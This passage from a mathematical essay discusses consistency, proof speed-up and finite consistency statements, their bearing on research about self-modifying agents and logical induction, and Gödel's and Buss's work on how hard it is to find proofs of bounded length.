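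Giving up axioms does not always reduce the risk of contradiction. Gödel proved in the 1930s that if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC. A reasoner who relies on the consistency of ZF therefore takes no further risk by using the axiom of choice.

A long record of success does not prove that a theory is consistent. The theory described earlier, with the false axiom about tower(2^100), is inconsistent, but nobody could ever write out the contradiction. The arithmetical conclusions of its short proofs are true, by the same argument that shows these proofs cannot reach a contradiction. Some other theory might have short proofs of false statements even though its contradiction is just as hard to find.

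Assumptions that researchers use for years can also turn out to be false. In his article on finite consistency, Pudlák compares his conjectures to axioms and cites the Exponential Time Hypothesis as an assumption that computer scientists use in this way. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm running in much less than exponential time can test whether logical formulas of a certain simple form are satisfiable. Aaronson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted the hypothesis.

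A cautious reasoner can still use a short proof of a Π1 sentence φ in S. T can prove Con(S) → φ without assuming anything about S, and the proof is little longer than what T needs to check the proof in S. The reasoner can record this implication and decide later whether to accept Con(S). Con(S) is the only assumption needed for every Π1 theorem the reasoner takes from S.

### Agents that reason about their successors

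The same problem arises in research on self-modifying AI agents. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers an agent that performs an action only if it can prove in T that the action achieves its goal. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule.

The agent cannot examine each of its successor's future actions. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each action succeeds. To conclude that the actions will succeed, the agent needs reflection for T, which Löb's theorem rules out. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, if T proves reflection for that theory, but then each generation has a weaker theory than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical workarounds but concede that these only partly solve the underlying problem.

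Fallenstein and Soares (2015) review this work in *Vingean Reflection*. An agent that could predict every action of a more intelligent successor would already be as intelligent as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms. They model this reasoning as formal proof, though they doubt that real agents would rely on proofs alone. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so restricting an agent to short proofs does not by itself remove the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses.

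The main results of these three papers depend on Löb's theorem or its bounded version, not on Gödel's speed-up theorem. Combining these results with the speed-up theorem suggests another disadvantage of weaker successors, though this is an inference and not a result from the papers. If T proves the consistency of the successor's theory, T has a speed-up over that theory beyond every computable bound. The successor would therefore be unable to prove some of T's theorems, and its proofs of some others would be too long to use. This does not show whether any of those theorems would matter for the agent's goals.

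*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) uses probability in place of proof. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them each day as a theory T proves more theorems. No polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits by betting against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

Two of their theorems concern finite consistency. For any computable function f, the probability that the algorithm assigns to Con_T(f(n)) on day n approaches 1 as n increases. The same holds for Con_S(f(n)), where S is any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if S is much stronger than T. A reasoner of this kind can therefore become confident that S has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length, without proving this itself.

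These theorems do not depend on speed-up either, but they could still be useful when proofs in T are very long. The lower bound on proofs of Con_T(n) implies that proofs of Con_T(f(n)) in T have at least f(n)^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. If f grows quickly, the algorithm becomes confident long before anyone could write out a proof in T. This comparison is again an inference from separate results.

The algorithm's probability for the full sentence Con(T) does not approach 1, because T does not prove it. The theorems describe only what happens eventually. No computable function can bound, for every theory, how long the algorithm must run before its probabilities reliably indicate whether that theory is consistent, because a program could use such a bound to decide which theories are consistent. The algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice.

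### Finding the short proof

So far, we have assumed that the reasoner is given the proof. The speed-up theorem shows that a short proof exists in S but gives no general method for finding one. With the alphabet of 18 symbols used earlier, there are about 10^1,255,272 strings of a million symbols, so checking them all is impossible in S too. A person or a program might still find the short proof by a better method, but nobody can write out a proof in T that is too long to fit in the universe.

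Faster checking would not help with the proof in T, because someone would still have to write out the whole proof. Pudlak describes a 1992 result on faster checking, the PCP theorem. If a proof is written in a special form, a verifier can tell with high probability whether it is correct by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits.

In a letter to von Neumann on 20 March 1956, Gödel considered machines that decide whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof with n symbols. He asked how fast the running time of the best possible machine grows with n in the worst case. *Automatability* (de Rezende, 2026), a lecture on how hard it is to find proofs, begins with this letter.

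If a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols in only about kn or kn² steps, for some constant k, Gödel thought the consequences would be "of the greatest importance". The machine could replace a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. The mathematician would choose n large enough that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. For proofs of a million symbols, kn² is k trillion steps, which a computer can manage if k is not too large.

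In a footnote, Gödel made an exception for the choice of axioms, which matters for speed-up. A machine searching for proofs of Con_PA(tower(6)) with at most ten million symbols would find none in PA but would find one in PA + Con(PA).

Gödel thought such a fast machine might well exist. The only lower bound he could see was linear, and mathematicians had found comparable savings over exhaustive search in other finite problems. Buss points out that the problem is now known to be NP-complete, so the existence of a machine this fast would imply P = NP.

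Gödel stated the linear lower bound without giving a proof, and Buss published one in 1995. Suppose that a machine M always decides correctly whether a formula has a proof with at most n symbols. For a small constant δ, Buss constructs a formula F that amounts to this:

*M does not accept this formula within δn steps.*

1. Suppose M accepts F within δn steps. Then F is false, so it has no proof, and M has given a wrong answer.
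2. So M does not accept F within δn steps, and F is true.
3. Buss shows that if F is true, it has a proof with at most n symbols. M must therefore accept it, but needs more than δn steps to do so.

For step 3, a proof with at most n symbols has to describe the whole run of M. Buss divides the machine's tape into blocks of about log n symbols, uses terms to represent their contents, and records the state of the computation only about once every log n steps. He also proved Stephen Cook's conjectured bound of about n/log n for nondeterministic machines, which can guess a proof and then check it. Neither bound rules out a machine that takes kn² steps.

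Buss has a separate, informal argument against Gödel's optimism. He assumes that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult, even for people and machines working together, and that some of this difficulty lies in determining whether a statement has a proof of moderate length. If both assumptions are true, no machine can reliably determine this in time kn or kn² with a moderate k.

Recent successes in automated mathematics make the first premise less secure than it was when Buss proposed it. Aaronson reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, on 23 November 2026. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. But finding proofs of particular theorems does not show that a machine could quickly decide every question about proofs of a given length. After these proofs, Aaronson raised his estimate of the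 probability that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

Even if T has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) when S is T + Con(T), a reasoner trying to certify S may have no efficient way to find them. Pudlák therefore also states a weaker conjecture, that no algorithm can construct such proofs in polynomial time.
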